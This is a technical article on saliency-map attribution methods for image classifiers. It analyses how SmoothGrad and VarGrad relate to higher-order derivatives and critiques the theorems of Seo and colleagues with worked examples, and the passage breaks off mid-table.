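# Noise injection and higher-order derivatives in saliency maps

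## Saliency maps and why noise is added to them

A saliency map is an array of numbers that measures how strongly each part of an input affects a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the array has one number per pixel, and people usually view it as an image in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the classifier's score the most. Saliency maps are the simplest of the attribution methods, which explain a single prediction by scoring the importance of every input feature.

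Saliency maps take little compute, but they tend to look like static. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposed adding random noise to many copies of the image, computing a map for each noisy copy, and averaging the maps. The average usually looks cleaner than the original map. A related method, VarGrad, takes the variance of the same maps instead of their average, and its results usually look cleaner too.

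### The score and its gradient

Let x be an input with d features, such as the pixel values of an image. The score function S(x) is the network output that needs explaining, usually the score of one class ("gazelle", say). The saliency map is the gradient of S, which collects the partial derivatives of the score, one per feature:

M(x) = ∇S(x) = (∂S/∂x₁, …, ∂S/∂x_d)

The made-up score S(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₁x₂² has two features, and its partial derivatives are 3 + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. At the input (1, 2), the score is 7 and the saliency map is (7, 4). Increasing x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.07, while increasing x₂ by 0.01 raises it by about 0.04, so x₁ matters more here. A saliency map describes the network only near one input, and at (3, 1) the map is (4, 6), so x₂ matters more there.

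*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought saliency maps to deep image classifiers. The paper starts with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the entries of the score's gradient with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes them all. For color images, the paper used the largest absolute derivative among the three channels at each pixel.

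Their raw maps did contain information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to seed a color segmentation and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Although their network had not been trained to locate objects, the method reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system was built for the task.

Papers use different numbers as the score. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the unnormalized class score to the probability that the softmax function computes from all the class scores, because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, assume a score taken after softmax or a similar squashing function. The choice affects the curvature of S, which considerably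 influences what the noise does.

### Why raw maps look grainy

For a photograph of a gazelle, the raw gradient of an ImageNet classifier matches the animal only roughly, and isolated bright pixels are scattered across the frame. Smilkov and colleagues left open two explanations for these pixels. The classifier may really depend on scattered pixels that look arbitrary to a person, or the derivative may fluctuate over distances too small to matter for the classification.

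Smilkov and colleagues leaned towards the view that the visual noise in saliency maps comes from meaningless fluctuations in the gradient, and supported it with a plot. They took one image and one pixel in it, drew a single random perturbation with standard deviation 0.01, and moved the image in a straight line towards its perturbed version. The original and perturbed images look identical to a human, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. Yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

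Such swings are unsurprising in networks that use ReLU, the usual activation function. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 as z rises past zero. A deep network contains many ReLU units, and a tiny change in the input can push z across zero in some of them. The derivative then jumps, although the score itself hardly changes.

One pixel of one image only illustrates the conjecture. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) provided broader evidence in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They proved that in a plain feedforward ReLU network with random initial weights, the correlation between the gradients at two different inputs is 1/2^L for L layers, under an assumption about how many units the two inputs activate in common. With ten layers, the correlation is below a thousandth, and a plot of the derivative against the input comes to resemble white noise. Skip connections,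 which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, slow the decay considerably when combined with suitable rescaling. The theorem covers networks at initialization, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to weaken during training. It therefore gives a reason to expect rough gradients in deep networks, but doesn't establish how rough a trained classifier's gradients are.

The fluctuation in the 2017 plot also does not fully explain grain. The plot follows a single pixel as the image changes, whereas grain is variation from pixel to pixel within one map. Fluctuation produces grain only if neighboring pixels do not fluctuate together. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) identified a mechanism that has this effect. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small window, so during backpropagation that position receives the whole gradient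 and its neighbors receive none. In a ResNet50 classifier, this left a checkerboard pattern, and the share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling changed the result markedly, which suggests that the architecture, more than anything the network had learned, is a source of the grain.

Muzellec and colleagues also filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and used the rest to predict how small perturbations change the output. The predictions were nearly as accurate as those from the full gradient. This is some evidence against the view that the scattered pixels are central to the decision, at least for the perturbations they tried.

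Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, directly challenged the same view. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of uniform random noise, and trained a convolutional network on the altered images. The patch held no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can highlight irrelevant features, and proposed that the noise in the maps appears because ReLU units let those features through.

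The experiment shows that a saliency map can highlight a patch that is useless for the task, but not that the map is "untruthful" about the network. A nonzero derivative on the patch means that the network's score does change when the patch changes. Kim and colleagues also cautioned that not all of the noise need correspond to irrelevant features. The two readings from 2017 are therefore less opposed than they seem. Apart from rounding, every speck in a raw map is a correct derivative, and the remaining dispute is whether a derivative at a single point is the right thing to show.

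*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that training also matters, since adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them, often have visibly sharper and sparser gradients. Raw maps can also miss important features. A feature can saturate the score, so that the score is flat around the actual input and the derivative is close to zero, even though removing the feature entirely would change the prediction. Methods such as Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input, address saturation, whereas SmoothGrad was developed in response to the speckled noise in raw maps.

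### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

If the derivative at a single point is erratic, its average over a neighborhood ought to be more informative. That was the reasoning of Smilkov and colleagues. An exact average over a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixel values is out of reach, so they estimated it by sampling:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here n is the number of noisy copies, and each εₖ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ (the noise level), drawn independently for each copy and feature.

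VarGrad first appeared in Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, who credit the idea to Jaime Smith and introduce it in two sentences as "a variance analog to SmoothGrad". With squares taken feature by feature,

VarGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ)² − SmoothGrad(x)²

The first term on the right, the average of the squared gradients, is itself an attribution method called SmoothGrad-Squared.

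Many implementations and some definitions drop the sign of each derivative before averaging. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average and treat the signed version separately, since the two have different mathematical properties. The formula from 2017 is the signed one. An invented case with three noisy copies and two pixels shows how far apart the results can be:

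| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | SmoothGrad (signed) | Average of absolute values | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pixel | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.007 |
| Erratic pixel | 5 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 3.3 | 14 |

Signed averaging removes the erratic pixel from the map, averaging without signs leaves it brighter than the other pixel, and VarGrad shows almost nothing but the erratic pixel. This makes VarGrad's success puzzling. If erratic derivatives are meaningless noise, a map of where they are most erratic should show only noise, yet VarGrad's maps tend to be sparse and to highlight the object. Adebayo and colleagues did not explain this, and their longer follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), gives only a one-line reference to the analysis by Seo and colleagues.

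### The experiments of 2017

Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad mainly on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and also on a small network for handwritten digits. They expressed the noise level as a fraction of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. On five gazelle photographs, with 50 noisy copies each, they judged that noise of 10 to 20% best balanced the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the image, although the ideal level varied from image to image. More copies made the map smoother, with little visible change beyond 50.

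These noise levels are larger than the perturbation in the fluctuation plot that motivated SmoothGrad. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 10% has ten times the perturbation's standard deviation. Noise at this level visibly changes the image, whereas the images used for the plot were indistinguishable to a human. The plot therefore shows that derivatives fluctuate within a tiny neighborhood, but SmoothGrad averages them over a much wider one, where the score may also change in ways that matter to the classification.

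Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with other methods by inspecting a random sample of 200 images by eye. They found its maps consistently more coherent than those from the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. The advantage was greatest for objects on a uniform background. In pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, SmoothGrad also seemed better at separating the pixels that mattered for each class. Adding noise to the training images cleaned up the maps further, and adding noise both during training and when computing the maps gave the most coherent results.

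Smilkov and colleagues did not score their maps quantitatively. They pointed out that no ground truth exists for what a correct map looks like, and followed earlier papers in judging maps by eye. That judgment depends partly on how the maps are displayed. Smilkov and colleagues capped extreme values at about the 99th percentile, without which a map can come out almost entirely black, and found absolute values clearer than signed ones for ImageNet.

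A map's visual coherence is weak evidence that it reflects what the network has learned. The sharpest maps in the 2017 comparison came from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, though it failed on some images. Adebayo and colleagues later replaced the trained weights of an Inception v3 network with random ones, layer by layer, and the Guided Backpropagation maps did not change. The 2017 paper acknowledged that SmoothGrad might work for some other reason, such as noise affecting different textures differently, and called for theoretical arguments for or against its explanation.

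The method and its settings spread regardless. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses noise of 5 to 20% and about 50 copies, for the same reason, that gradients are erratic. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) call SmoothGrad standard for images but find that it works poorly for weather forecasting. Noise that changed their model's forecast by only about 1% moved the bright regions of the map nearby, and averaging displaced regions pixel by pixel blurs them.

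### The calculus behind the dispute

Working out what an average of noisy gradients contains takes four standard ideas. The first is Taylor expansion, which predicts a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. In one variable,

f(t + h) = f(t) + f′(t)h + ½f″(t)h² + ⅙f‴(t)h³ + …

For small h, including more terms in the sum reduces the error, provided the derivatives exist. In the two-feature example, holding x₁ at 1 and letting x₂ vary gives f(t) = 3 + t². A step of 0.01 from t = 2 raises f by 0.0401. The first derivative accounts for 0.04 and the second derivative for the remaining 0.0001. Higher-order derivatives are those of order two or more.

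With several features, there is a second derivative for every pair. The Hessian is the square matrix of these derivatives, with ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ in row i and column j. It measures the curvature of the score and, since the saliency map consists of first derivatives, how the map changes when the input moves. In the example at (1, 2), its rows are (0, 4) and (4, 2), so a small increase h in x₂ raises the saliency of x₁ by about 4h and that of x₂ by 2h.

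The Laplacian, written Δ, summarizes a function's curvature as the sum of its second derivatives with respect to each feature alone. These derivatives are the diagonal entries of the Hessian, so ΔS = 0 + 2 = 2 in the example. When the Laplacian is positive at a point, the function's average over a small sphere centered there exceeds its value at the point.

Gaussian convolution replaces the value of a function f at each point with a weighted average of the values around it, where the weights follow a Gaussian bell curve of width σ. The result at x equals the expected value of f(x + ε) for Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ. Convolution leaves straight lines unchanged, turns t² into t² + σ², and shrinks rapid oscillations much more than slow ones. Gaussian blur in photo editing is the same operation applied across neighboring pixels of one picture, whereas SmoothGrad averages each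 pixel's derivative over neighboring inputs, without mixing the derivatives of different pixels.

As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad approaches the Gaussian convolution of the gradient, and Smilkov and colleagues described it as smoothing the gradient. A year later, Seo and colleagues concluded that it does not smooth the gradient but adds a series of higher-order derivatives to it. What does the average of noisy gradients compute, and does that make it a better explanation than the raw gradient, either steadier under small changes to the input or more faithful to what the network does?

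## The average of noisy gradients as a series of derivatives

Seo and colleagues wanted a formula for SmoothGrad that contains the noise level σ but no random numbers. They expanded the gradient at each noisy copy of the input as a Taylor series around the original, then averaged the series term by term. Their Theorem 1 expresses SmoothGrad as the ordinary saliency map plus a series of higher-order derivatives of the score, each multiplied by a power of σ. The algebra is correct, but the further conclusion that SmoothGrad therefore does not smooth is mostly wrong.

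### One input feature

Suppose the input is a single number x, so that the saliency map is just the slope S′(x). At a noisy copy x + ε, the Taylor expansion of the slope is

S′(x + ε) = S′(x) + S″(x)ε + (1/2)S‴(x)ε² + (1/6)S⁽⁴⁾(x)ε³ + (1/24)S⁽⁵⁾(x)ε⁴ + …

SmoothGrad averages this expression over the copies. The derivatives at x are the same for every copy, so the averaging affects only the powers of ε. With many copies, the average of each power approaches its expected value, which statisticians call a moment of the noise. The Gaussian bell curve is symmetric, so ε and −ε are equally likely, and the odd powers cancel. The even moments are σ², 3σ⁴, 15σ⁶ and in general (2p)!σ²ᵖ/(2ᵖp!). Substituting them gives

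average of S′(x + ε) = S′(x) + (σ²/2)S‴(x) + (σ⁴/8)S⁽⁵⁾(x) + (σ⁶/48)S⁽⁷⁾(x) + …

The second derivative drops out of the average. If the slope rises steadily from left to right, the noisy copies to the right of x have a larger slope than x, those to the left have a smaller one, and the differences cancel. The average differs from S′(x) only when S′ is curved. If S′ has a local peak at x, then S‴ is negative or zero there, nearby copies on both sides have smaller slopes, and the average is lower than S′(x).

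### Many input features

With d features, a Taylor expansion also contains mixed derivatives, and keeping track of them takes some notation. Let s = (s₁, …, s_d) be a list of whole numbers that says how many times to differentiate with respect to each feature, let DˢM be the resulting derivative of the saliency map M, and let s! stand for s₁!s₂!⋯s_d!. In this notation, Theorem 1 reads

SmoothGrad(x) ≈ M(x) + Σₛ (DˢM(x)/s!) · Πₘ [sₘ! σ^(sₘ) / (2^(sₘ/2) (sₘ/2)!)] + R

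The sum runs over the lists whose entries are all even and add up to 2, 4, 6 and so on, up to a chosen order l. R is the remainder. Terms for lists with an odd entry are zero because the noise is independent across features, so each term's average contains a product of moments, and the odd moments are zero. For example, the term with ε₁ε₂ vanishes, but the one with ε₁²ε₂² remains.

The formula simplifies a good deal. The factor s! cancels against the factorials in the product. For two features, the terms with σ⁴ then become

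(σ⁴/8)∂₁⁴M + (σ⁴/4)∂₁²∂₂²M + (σ⁴/8)∂₂⁴M = (σ⁴/8)(∂₁² + ∂₂²)²M

where ∂₁ means differentiation with respect to the first feature. The expression in the last bracket is the Laplacian, Δ. The same thing happens at every order and for any number of features, because the coefficients are exactly those that come from multiplying out a power of a sum. The whole series therefore collapses to

SmoothGrad(x) = ∇S + (σ²/2)Δ∇S + (σ⁴/8)Δ²∇S + … = Σₚ (σ²/2)ᵖ Δᵖ∇S(x)/p!

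with p running from 0 upwards and Δᵖ meaning the Laplacian applied p times to each entry of the map. This version assumes unlimited copies and a score for which the series converges to the average.

The order of differentiation does not matter, so the first correction, Δ∇S, equals ∇ΔS, the gradient of the Laplacian, which consists of third derivatives. The Hessian does not appear in the series, so SmoothGrad does not add curvature information to the saliency map. For a quadratic score, however strongly curved, SmoothGrad with unlimited copies returns exactly the raw map at every noise level.

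The only nonzero third derivative of the earlier example S = 3x₁ + x₁x₂² is 2, obtained by differentiating once by x₁ and twice by x₂. The Laplacian of S is 2x₁, the gradient of the Laplacian is (2, 0), and all higher corrections vanish. SmoothGrad therefore adds exactly σ² to the saliency of x₁ and nothing to that of x₂. At the input (1, 2) with σ = 0.5, the map changes from (7, 4) to (7.25, 4). The Hessian entries in the row for x₂ are 4 and 2 at this input, but they do not affect the smoothed saliency of x₂.

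### What the theorem assumes

Seo and colleagues require a large number of copies, and the usual 50 can be too few to reveal the correction. In the example, the saliency of x₁ averaged over 50 copies has an expected value of 7.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, which is larger than the correction of 0.25. Nearly all of this error comes from the second derivatives, which cancel only if the noise averages to exactly zero. Over 50 random draws it never quite does, so the Hessian affects any map computed in practice, even though it is absent from the limit.

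The theorem also requires the score to have continuous derivatives up to order l + 2 on a closed ball that contains the input and every noisy copy. Many networks do not have these derivatives, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The ball is an awkward condition even for a score that has them, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size. The ball must grow as one draws more copies, but the theorem is accurate only with many copies.

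The bound on the remainder R is proportional to a power of σ times the map's largest derivative of order l + 1 anywhere in the ball. Cutting the series off early is therefore safe if the high-order derivatives stay modest over the whole region that the noise reaches. We can't determine this from the derivatives at x alone.

A small σ does not guarantee small corrections. Seo and colleagues illustrated their paper with maps from an Inception v3 network, using 50 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.025, which makes the coefficient σ²/2 only about 0.0003. But the Laplacian sums second derivatives over all the features, and a color image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 features. The first correction to a pixel's saliency is therefore about 84 times the average second derivative of that saliency. The size of this correction depends on how large the second derivatives are and how much they cancel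 in the sum.

Seo and colleagues did not measure any of these terms and called direct computation of the series intractable. For an image of this size, the first correction to one entry of the map involves 268,203 third derivatives, and the second involves about 36 billion different fifth derivatives. Their experiments show what SmoothGrad maps look like, but not how much each derivative contributes to them. In practice, running SmoothGrad estimates the sum of the series with far less computation.

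### The older calculation for training noise

In the 1990s, several researchers had already used the same expansion to explain why adding noise to a network's inputs during training often makes it perform better on new data. Smilkov and colleagues noted a parallel between this practice and their own method. Seo and colleagues cite the 1990s work as a precedent for applying Taylor's theorem to noise in networks.

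The best-known version is by Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Take a network with one input and one output y(x), and a target value t. Training minimizes the squared error (1/2)(y − t)². Averaging this error over small input noise of standard deviation σ, with the same cancellation of odd moments, adds

(σ²/2)[(y′)² + (y − t)y″]

to it. The second part contains a second derivative and can be negative without limit, which makes it a poor thing to minimize. Bishop showed that it can be ignored. At the minimum, the network's output is close to the average target for each input, so y − t averages out to nearly zero, and what remains of the second part is too small to count at this order. The first part is a penalty on steep slopes. Training with a little noise is therefore equivalent to training without noise while penalizing large first derivatives,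 a form of what statisticians call Tikhonov regularization.

An (1996) likewise found in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* that input noise adds penalty terms to the training objective. He described these terms as related to the usual regularization penalties but distinct from them. In his simulations, input noise improved performance on new data in both a regression and a classification problem, while noise added to the weights helped only with classification.

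Training noise changes the weights, and the quantity averaged is a squared error, so a squared first derivative appears. SmoothGrad leaves the weights alone and averages the gradient itself, so its first correction is a third derivative, which is not squared. Bishop's interpretation of the derivative terms still applies to SmoothGrad. He took them to describe how noise discourages a network from fitting individual data points too closely. The derivatives were the mechanism of smoothing, so their presence in the formula was no reason to doubt that the noise had a smoothing effect.

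Bishop stated that his equivalence holds only when the noise is small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) took up that limitation in *Noise Injection*. They pointed out that averaging over Gaussian noise acts like the heat kernel, which describes how heat spreads from a point. They also found that the accuracy of a Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally, not just near the training data. Both descriptions, the Taylor series and the spreading of heat, also apply to SmoothGrad.

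### Derivatives as a form of smoothing

Seo and colleagues argued that if SmoothGrad smoothed the gradient, its formula for large n should contain a term that corresponds to smoothing. They saw no such term in Theorem 1, which contains the gradient and a series of higher-order derivatives, so they concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth".

A moving average shows what is wrong with this test. Someone who wants to smooth a curve f might replace each value by the mean of three values, one at the point and one at a distance h on either side. Taylor expansion turns this mean into

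(1/3)[f(x − h) + f(x) + f(x + h)] = f(x) + (h²/3)f″(x) + (h⁴/36)f⁗(x) + …

A moving average can also be written as the original function plus a series of its higher-order derivatives, with no separate term for smoothing. The same reasoning would therefore wrongly imply that a moving average does not smooth. The series equals the average, so its derivative terms are the change that smoothing makes to the original function.

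The sign of the Laplacian shows whether the surrounding values are higher or lower on average, so adding the first correction, (σ²/2)ΔM, moves each value towards the average of its neighborhood, which lowers peaks and fills hollows. If M were the temperature at each point of a metal plate, SmoothGrad would be the temperature after the heat had spread for a time proportional to σ². The full series is the standard solution of the heat equation, written in powers of time.

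The identity behind this does not need a Taylor series. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved that SmoothGrad with unlimited copies is the exact gradient of a different model, which one obtains by convolving the original score with a Gaussian. Their interest was in attacks that change an explanation without changing the prediction, and they used the result to analyze how well SmoothGrad resists them. The proof is short. In one variable, the smoothed score is

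S_σ(x) = average of S(x + ε) = ∫ S(z) q(z − x) dz

where q is the Gaussian bell curve of width σ. On the right-hand side, x appears only inside q. To find the slope of the smoothed score, it is therefore enough to differentiate the bell curve and leave the network alone. The derivative of q(z − x) with respect to x is q(z − x) multiplied by (z − x)/σ², and so

S_σ′(x) = average of ε S(x + ε)/σ²

Integration by parts, known in this setting as Stein's lemma, shows that the average of S′(x + ε) equals the same expression, so the gradient of the averaged score equals the average of the gradients.

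The argument uses no derivative beyond the first. Wang and colleagues assume that the score is bounded and locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any small region it changes no faster than some fixed rate. Sarpong and Commey assume instead that the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial, which also covers unbounded scores. Ordinary ReLU classifiers meet these conditions, whether the score is taken before or after the softmax, even though their higher derivatives are a problem for Theorem 1.

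Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derived the same identity from the textbook rule that differentiating a convolution gives the same result as differentiating one of the two functions first and then convolving. They require a smoothing function to be zero outside a bounded region. The Gaussian doesn't meet this requirement, but the identity doesn't depend on it. They also designed four alternatives to the Gaussian, including a flat, box-shaped kernel that makes SmoothGrad a moving average of the gradient.

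In mathematics, a smooth function has derivatives of every order. Gaussian convolution produces such a function from any score that meets these conditions, even one with kinks. In this sense, the map that SmoothGrad approaches is smooth, and the description by Smilkov and colleagues was accurate.

### A sine wave as a test case

An oscillating score allows an exact comparison between the average and its series. Take S(x) = sin(ωx)/ω, where a larger ω means a faster oscillation. The slope is cos(ωx), which swings between −1 and 1 for every ω and equals 1 at x = 0. Differentiating the slope twice multiplies it by −ω². At x = 0 the series is therefore

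1 − σ²ω²/2 + (σ²ω²/2)²/2! − (σ²ω²/2)³/3! + … = exp(−σ²ω²/2)

The right-hand side is also the exact average of cos(ωε) over Gaussian noise, so the two descriptions agree once the series is complete. Partial sums are another matter. With σ = 0.5:

| Terms included, at x = 0 | Slow wave (ω = 1) | Fast wave (ω = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient only | 1 | 1 |
| Up to the third derivative | 0.875 | −11.5 |
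| Up to the fifth derivative | 0.8828 | 66.6 |
| Up to the seventh derivative | 0.8825 | −258.9 |
| Exact average | 0.8825 | 0.000004 |

For the slow wave, the series with one correction term gives 0.875, close to the true value of 0.882. For the fast wave, it gives −11.5 when the true value is almost zero, and the next few terms make the error larger. The terms grow to about 30,000 before they shrink, and the series needs derivatives up to the 87th to get within one millionth of the true value.

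Theorem 1 holds for both waves. If we cut off the series after the third derivative, the bound on the remainder is about 0.03 for the slow wave and about 33 for the fast one. For the fast wave, this guarantees only that the average gradient, which is close to zero, is within 33 of the truncated series' value of −11.5. The terms of the series are not a usable approximation there, so we can't infer anything about SmoothGrad from their size.

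The exact average is tiny because positive and negative slopes cancel. The fast wave repeats every 0.63 units, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 scatters the copies over several repetitions. With only 50 copies, the cancellation is imperfect and typically leaves an error of about 0.1, still far below the raw value of 1.

For any x, the exact average is exp(−σ²ω²/2)cos(ωx). SmoothGrad keeps the shape of the wave and reduces its amplitude, slightly for the slow wave and almost completely for the fast one. If a score contains both waves, so that its slope is cos(x) + cos(10x), SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives 0.88cos(x), with almost none of the fast wave left. Smilkov and colleagues hoped the method would remove the gradient's rapid fluctuation and keep the slower trend, as it does here. The series cut off after the third derivative instead gives 0.875cos(x) − 11.5cos(10x), in which the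 fast wave is more than eleven times as large as before.

The 2018 conclusion may have looked plausible because differentiation amplifies rapid oscillations, so adding a few higher-order derivatives to the gradient can make it rougher. The infinite series makes it smoother, because its enormous terms alternate in sign and cancel almost perfectly.

The version of SmoothGrad that takes absolute values before averaging would give about 0.64 for the fast wave, the average absolute value of a cosine over many cycles. Sarpong and Commey point out that the identity with the smoothed model does not hold for this version. Theorem 1 does not hold either, because the absolute value of the slope has a kink wherever the slope crosses zero.

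### What survives of the conclusion

Seo and colleagues also compared seven attribution methods by what their formulas contain. Only SmoothGrad and VarGrad had higher-order derivatives, while the raw saliency map and Integrated Gradients were among those without. This supported their conjecture that higher-order derivatives are related to good explanations, but the contrast depends on which formulas one chooses to expand.

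Integrated Gradients multiplies its average gradient along the path by x − x₀, where x₀ is the baseline. With one feature, this comes to S(x) − S(x₀), and a Taylor expansion around x gives

S(x) − S(x₀) = (x − x₀)S′(x) − (1/2)(x − x₀)²S″(x) + (1/6)(x − x₀)³S‴(x) − …

This expansion also contains higher-order derivatives, including the second derivative that SmoothGrad lacks. Any method that uses gradients at points other than x has an expansion of this kind if the score is differentiable enough times. The derivatives at x express information about the surrounding points, so their presence does not distinguish SmoothGrad from other methods that use such information.

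The conclusion is sound under some readings that Seo and colleagues did not argue for. In one of them, "smooth" describes how a map looks as a picture. The convolution does not mix the derivatives of different pixels, so it does not guarantee that neighboring pixels within one map will have similar values. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ + x₁³ has an even raw map, (1, 1), at the input (0, 0). With σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad gives (1.75, 1), because the cubic term makes the slope for x₁ larger on both sides of zero. So neither the series nor the convolution explains by itself why SmoothGrad maps of photographs look less grainy.

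Averaging a finite number of copies leaves some roughness. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps as the input moves, and so does an average of 50 gradients with fixed noise. When one copy crosses a kink, the average jumps by a fiftieth of the jump in that copy's gradient. The average can jump in more places, since any of the 50 copies can cause a jump. The computed map is steadier in that its jumps are small, but only the limit of infinitely many copies is strictly smooth.

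The original sentence is most defensible when read literally. SmoothGrad leaves the gradient of the score function S as rough as it was. The smooth gradient is that of S_σ, the score averaged over noisy inputs, which the network does not use for classification. For the fast sine wave at x = 0, the raw slope of 1 correctly predicts how a very small change in the input will affect the score. The SmoothGrad value of almost zero would predict this badly, although it correctly describes the average slope over the surrounding half unit or so.

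Both views persist. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes SmoothGrad as a method for smoothing out the noise in gradients, but also recommends Seo and colleagues for an in-depth study of its variants. The two views are compatible if one accepts the 2018 paper's theorem but not its inference about smoothing.

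## The variance of noisy gradients and its independence from the gradient

The series for SmoothGrad begins with the raw saliency map. Seo and colleagues expanded VarGrad, the variance of the same noisy gradients, and found no raw map in the result. From this expansion, their Theorem 2, they drew two conclusions that they found counterintuitive: VarGrad is independent of the gradient of the score function, and its result "is not related to the saliency map". The first conclusion is true and can be proved in two lines. The second does not follow from it, and simple networks are counterexamples. The series in the theorem is also wrong beyond its leading term, but this error does not affect the independence result.

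### Why the gradient drops out

For a feature i, the derivative at a noisy copy of the input equals the derivative at the original input, Mᵢ(x), plus the change the noise causes. Mᵢ(x) is the same for every copy. Variance measures how far values spread around their average, and adding the same number to every value shifts the average without changing the spread, so Mᵢ(x) cancels out of the variance. This holds for any noise level and any number of copies, and it doesn't require a Taylor expansion.

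VarGrad therefore cannot detect a linear part of the score. The earlier example, S = 3x₁ + x₁x₂², has the raw map (7, 4) at the input (1, 2). Changing the coefficient 3 to −4 reduces the saliency of x₁ to zero, and changing it to 3,000 raises the saliency to 3,004, but VarGrad stays the same. If the whole score is linear, VarGrad is zero for every feature, even though a linear model is the one case where the weights are an obvious measure of importance.

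What remains in the variance is the change that the noise causes. To first order, the Hessian H gives this change:

Mᵢ(x + ε) ≈ Mᵢ(x) + Hᵢ₁ε₁ + Hᵢ₂ε₂ + … + H_id ε_d

The noise values are independent and each has variance σ², so the variances of the separate terms add up:

VarGradᵢ(x) ≈ σ²(Hᵢ₁² + Hᵢ₂² + … + H_id²)

The leading term of VarGrad is therefore σ² times the squared length of the feature's row of the Hessian. In the example, the rows are (0, 4) and (4, 2), so with σ = 0.5 this term is 4 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. The exact values are 4.125 and 5.25. VarGrad ranks x₂ above x₁, the reverse of the raw map's order.

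VarGrad also measures the random error in a SmoothGrad map, because dividing it by the number of copies gives the squared standard error of the average. For x₁, the standard error is √(4.125/50) ≈ 0.29, as found earlier.

A Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ is a natural measure of how features i and j interact. *SmoothHess* (2023), a paper on feature interactions in ReLU networks, describes an earlier method, Gradient-NID, that uses Hᵢⱼ² as the interaction strength. Under this interpretation, the leading term of VarGrad is the sum of a feature's squared interactions with every feature, including itself. A feature therefore gets a high score if its influence depends heavily on the surrounding values. Sarpong and Commey similarly interpret VarGrad as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable.

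Their running example, the score x₁x₂, shows how much such a quantity can differ from the gradient. The raw map is (x₂, x₁), which is blank at (0, 0) and very lopsided at (0.1, 5). VarGrad is (σ², σ²) at every input.

### The covariances missing from Theorem 2

Seo and colleagues wanted the whole series and not just its leading term. In the notation of the previous section, with εˢ standing for the product ε₁^(s₁)⋯ε_d^(s_d), their result amounts to

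VarGrad(x) ≈ Σₛ (DˢM(x)/s!)² · Var(εˢ) + remainder

The sum runs over all lists s whose entries add up to between 1 and l, where l is even. The paper splits the sum into three groups because the form of Var(εˢ) depends on which entries are odd. For a single feature, the variances of ε, ε² and ε³ are σ², 2σ⁴ and 15σ⁶.

Every term in this series is a square multiplied by a variance, but the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances only when the summed terms are uncorrelated. In general, each pair of terms also contributes twice its covariance.

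The paper's appendix considers only some of the covariances between Taylor terms. It sorts the terms into odd and even orders, and correctly shows that an odd term and an even term have zero covariance. Equation 35 then replaces the variance of each group with the sum of its terms' variances, which omits the covariances between terms of the same parity. Many of these are not zero. For instance, the noise ε and its cube ε³ always have the same sign, and their covariance is the fourth moment, 3σ⁴. With two features, ε₁ and ε₁ε₂² are also correlated.

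A score with one feature is enough to show the effect. Let the slope be S′(x) = ax + bx³ and take the input x = 0. The slope at a noisy copy is aε + bε³, which averages to zero, so its variance is the average of its square:

average of (a²ε² + 2abε⁴ + b²ε⁶) = a²σ² + 6abσ⁴ + 15b²σ⁶

Theorem 2 gives a²σ² + 15b²σ⁶, without the middle term. For a = 1 and b = −0.3, the results are:

| Noise level σ | Exact variance | Theorem 2 |
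|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
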